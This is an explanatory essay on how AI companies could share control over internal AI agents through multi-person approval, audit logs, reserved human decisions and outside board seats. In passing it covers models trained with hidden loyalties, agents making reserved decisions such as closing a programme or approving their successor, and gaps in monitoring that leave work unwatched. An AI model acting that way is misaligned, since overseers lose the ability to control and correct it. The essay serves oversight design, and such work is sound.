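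Two new bodies would apply these policies. A team of employees would test each model before anyone used it internally, put the restrictions in place and report the results. An independent board would then decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it and for what purpose. The board could review usage daily, audit permissions and consult outside experts. Stix and colleagues think outside experts would have fewer conflicts of interest as board members than employees would, and suggest government officials as an alternative once models raise national security concerns.

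Regulators already control some products before anyone sells them. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer needs a permit to test an unregistered pesticide, and the regulator can refuse to issue one.

Stix and colleagues designed their board to prevent loss of control and hidden accumulation of power, not to set research priorities. But a board that decides what a model may be used for has some say over those priorities, since it could allow work on vaccines but not on weapons. Most of the restrictions would apply only after tests had found dangerous capabilities, so executives would keep most of their ordinary choices.

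Narrow access can also concentrate power. If only one team may use the best model, nobody else can check what that team is doing with it. Forethought therefore recommends that no team or small group of executives have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute. The two proposals are compatible if a company restricts a dangerous model to certain uses but gives access to people from several teams who don't all report to the same manager.

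### Approval by several people

Forethought would require more people to approve projects that use a lot of compute. Such projects carry more risk of giving a model loyalties that others can't detect, or of producing a powerful model without safeguards. Stix and colleagues mention that access to AI systems could be modeled on the dual-control systems for nuclear weapons, which prevent one person from acting alone.

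The number of approvals required matters a lot. As a made-up example, suppose each approver independently lets through 20% of harmful projects and 90% of good ones.

| Rule | Harmful projects approved | Good projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 20% | 90% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 97% |
| All three must agree | 1% | 73% |

Requiring approval from two out of three people stops more harmful projects and blocks fewer good ones than relying on a single approver. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly all harmful projects but also blocks more than a quarter of the good ones, so a company might save it for steps it couldn't reverse. These gains shrink if the approvers all rely on the same agent's briefing.

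### Records of instructions

The people who approve the agents' work also need to know whether the agents did what the company approved. Stix and colleagues recommend logs detailed enough for a later audit, possibly by resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Forethought wants companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, and to publish a redacted version of this information.

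Keeping such records will get harder as agents start other agents. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote in a post cited by Bodkin and colleagues that Anthropic was on the third of his "Steps of AI Adoption" and pushing toward the fourth, at which Claude starts most agents. One sentence from an executive could then reach thousands of agents through layers of instructions that no person wrote. The record would have to connect each agent's task to the human request that led to it.

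When agents delegate work or cross company boundaries, somebody has to be responsible for the whole chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this responsibility to whoever operates the system that coordinates the agents.

Records also have to cover all the agents. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic reports monitoring coverage only for its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI reports monitoring most, but not all, of the settings in which it uses frontier models. An executive who wanted to keep a project secret would have reason to run it where it isn't monitored.

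### Agents that refuse

Forethought also recommends training agents to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or give a model a secret loyalty. In a private company, agents shouldn't help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. If somebody asked for help with a coup, the agents would alert independent people, which Forethought calls "AI whistleblowing".

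Agents could be told to refuse to hide work from people entitled to see it, such as the approvers and the board. This would be better than a rule against all secret work, which would be unreasonable because companies have good reasons to keep a merger or an unpatched security flaw confidential.

Some legitimate research also looks suspicious. A safety team may build a model with a hidden loyalty to find out whether auditors can detect it. Forethought suggests that agents could help with such work only after several people approve it. Alternatively, the company could allow it by default, then check the logs against the researcher's official duties.

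It is unclear who should interpret the rules in doubtful cases. If agents followed the intentions of the rules' writers, the writers would have too much power. If agents always deferred to a committee, the committee could use them to seize power. If agents relied only on the text, they might act on an unforeseen loophole. Forethought's firmest recommendation is to test the rules in advance against an enormous number of strange cases.

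False alarms would be another problem. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If they wrongly reported a person once in every million decisions, the company would receive over 1,000 false reports a month. Its staff were reading only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so most reports would go first to another AI system unless the company hired many more reviewers.

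### Decisions that stay with people

A reserved decision is one that a company commits to keep in human hands. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a general list could include decisions to:

- approve a costly training run or scale up experiments
- put a model into use, inside or outside the company
- weaken oversight of agents
- choose which version of a model to develop further
- approve, delay or pause work because of its risks
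- retire or replace a model

They would also have companies report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway.

Their list is mostly about safety, and it omits decisions to move large numbers of agents from one line of research to another. A company that adopted it word for word could let an agent close its biology programme. To protect the research agenda, the list would need to include those decisions. It should also include changes to what agents refuse to do, because otherwise an executive could order a more obedient version and remove the check that refusals provide.

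A decision reserved for people can still be made by one person alone. A chief executive who personally approved every training run would satisfy the list and still have sole command. The most consequential decisions therefore need more than one human decision-maker.

People can't approve everything that agents do. The Singapore Consensus recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirements as agents prove reliable. Relaxing them makes sense for common tasks, where a company can collect a long record of performance. It is less convincing for a decision that comes up twice a year, because a company can learn little from thousands of successful debugging jobs about whether an agent should approve its successor.

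Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking the resources that agents can use without approval. In support, they cite *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues say the paper treats an agent's autonomy as one of the things that determine how much oversight it needs. An agent that makes code run faster has few important choices to make, but one that designs new models could influence how its successor learns and how the company tests it. The second agent therefore needs closer oversight, even if it uses fewer chips.

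The people on an approval committee may also lose real authority if they approve whatever agents recommend. A separate RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), recommends tracking how many humans are in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. If a committee of five needs three votes and two members always follow the same agent's advice, the agent's recommendation needs only one more vote to pass. The report also recommends that organisations assess whether they could return decisions to people, which would require keeping staff who still know how to make them.

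### What companies have adopted

Frontier AI companies have adopted parts of this arrangement, mostly to protect their models or prevent catastrophic misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, required authorization from two people. Its safety policy at the time also gave major decisions about risk to both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder like the chief executive, so the policy divided these decisions without involving anyone very independent.

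Anthropic has gone furthest in telling its models to refuse. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says the model should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers Anthropic's main public models and acknowledges that the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it, and a secret internal project might use one of those.

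Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework covers significant agents that the company uses only internally. OpenAI's safety committee and internal teams can also stop some work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have embedded assessors.

As far as public documents show, neither company requires several people to approve a large change in what its agents study. People still set research priorities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026). Companies could therefore write approval rules while they still have people with experience of these decisions. Rachel Steratore, a co-author of the RAND paper, also argues for preparing now, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

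### Moving 40% of the agents to a secret project

A company's chief executive might want to move 12,000 of its 30,000 agents, or 40%, to work on a new hacking system. She might say rivals would copy the project if they heard about it, and so want only four people to know.

If she has sole command, she gives the order and the agents start within hours. The few employees who carry out the order know about it. Other teams notice that they have fewer agents, but she can tell them the company needs the capacity for a training run. The board could dismiss her if it found out. The agents might refuse, depending on their training and how she described the work.

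Suppose a company that sells coding tools requires approval for any project that uses more than 5% of its agents. Two of three people must agree, out of the chief scientist, the head of safety and the head of security. Someone who wants to use the agents to break into other people's computers would have to tell all three what the project is for. They might ask why the company needs to do this, or approve a smaller version with an end date.

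All three report to her, however, and she could replace anyone who refused. The rule would be much stronger if the board alone could remove an approver and every refusal went to the board automatically.

In the last version, the project also needs the agreement of an outside member, appointed by a body the chief executive doesn't control, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation. The outside member learns of the project before any agents move, and can stop it even if all three insiders support it. The company can still keep the project secret from rivals. If the outsider had only one of four votes and three were enough to approve the project, the insiders could go ahead without the outsider's agreement, though the outsider would still know about it.

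| Arrangement | Who learns of it in advance | Who can stop it | How she could split it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole command | The people who carry out the order | The board, if it finds out; agents, if they refuse | She has no need to |
| Internal approval | The three approvers as well | Any two approvers, until she replaces them | Several requests below 5%, made through different managers |
| Approval with an outside seat | The outside member as well | The outside member alone, or any two inside approvers | The same way, unless the approvers can see the total |

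If the rule were badly written, she could easily evade it by splitting the project. The 5% threshold is 1,500 agents, so she could make nine requests for about 1,333 agents each and give each project an innocuous name. She might not even have to take agents from other teams. If the company's fleet quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, it would grow from 30,000 to 50,000 agents in about four and a half months. She could assign all 20,000 new agents to the secret project, which would then have 40% of the fleet.

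American banking law deals with a similar problem. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The company could likewise add up all requests that have the same purpose or serve the same person, and prohibit splitting them. It could also limit total unreviewed confidential work to 5% of the fleet. The nine requests would then count as one, and so would the new agents.

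She could still lie about what the projects were for. Random checks would probably expose a lie on this scale. If 40% of the agents were working on the secret project, an inspector who read the records of ten randomly chosen agents would have a 99% chance of picking at least one who was working on it. For a project with 2% of the agents, the chance would be only 18%. These figures assume that the records are complete and that the inspector recognises the project, but they suggest that a company could detect a very large secret project by reading only a few agents' records.

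### Seats and access for outsiders

Most of the protection in the last version comes from a person whom the chief executive can't dismiss. A government could fill that position, though this would carry the same risk of political pressure as a regulator's power to block models. Forethought recommends contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous projects. It also wants representatives of the legislature involved in oversight, including several people from each major party, so that the president and a chief executive couldn't decide everything between themselves.

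Rival companies would understand the research best, but they would also learn one another's plans and could use the meetings to divide up markets. A retired researcher nominated jointly by several rivals would have less of a conflict of interest. Members of the public would know less about the science but might be more likely to ask who could get hurt. Without staff and time to study proposals, they would tend to follow the insiders.

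Outsiders could also get access to the same internal systems as the executives. A veto lets them stop a project, while access lets them examine a proposal with an equally capable model or do different research. If a capability is too dangerous to publish, Forethought would give trusted outsiders the same access as the company's executives, or at least let them monitor how it is used. The outsiders would depend on the capability:

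| Capability | Who should have access or oversight, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| AI research | Employees on several teams, auditors and evaluators |
| Hacking | First, the people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring |
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, and otherwise several independent groups |

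Giving two people access to the same model doesn't give them equal power if one has far more compute. If a chief executive had 12,000 agents, a board with ten copies of the model could check some of her claims but couldn't repeat the agents' work.

### Leaks, delays and collusion

If each party to a decision had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, three parties would have about a 6% chance of at least one leak, and ten would have about 18%. This is a good reason to let more people vote on projects than have access to the model and its technical details. An approver needs to know a project's purpose, size and main risks, but usually doesn't need a copy of the model or the details of how it works.

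Shared command also takes time, but few decisions would need several approvals. If the company made one such decision a month and each took two days, the largest projects would start slightly later and others would be unaffected. In an emergency, a single approver could let a small project begin while the others reviewed it. The company could also let any one approver pause a project but require several to restart it. This rule would favour caution, but pausing can also do harm if the agents are repairing a security flaw that attackers are already using.

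When approvers share responsibility, each may assume that somebody else has studied the proposal. Suppose one approver working alone has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Three equally careful approvers would have a 49% chance between them, if their chances were independent. But if each relied on the others and had only a 5% chance, their combined chance would be 14%, which is lower than that of one approver working alone. Giving each approver a separate question and requiring signed reasons should help.

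Testing approvers with deliberately flawed proposals would also help. Pistillo and colleagues note that American airport security tests screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. They add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results may be better than everyday performance.

Collusion is harder to prevent because the approvers may want the same thing. Three executives with valuable shares could all support a reckless project without any agreement between them. It would help to include an outsider with no shares and to have different bodies appoint the approvers. Even then, the approvers might trade votes for one another's favourite projects, and nobody would notice from the voting record unless they checked it for this.

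Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Contracts with a government are harder to undo because neither side can change them alone, and approvers who would lose influence have a reason to resist. Rules that barely slow work are also easier to defend than rules that obstruct everyone. Forethought expects that some leaders would try to take power only if they had an easy opportunity. Shared command could stop those leaders even if it failed against someone more determined.
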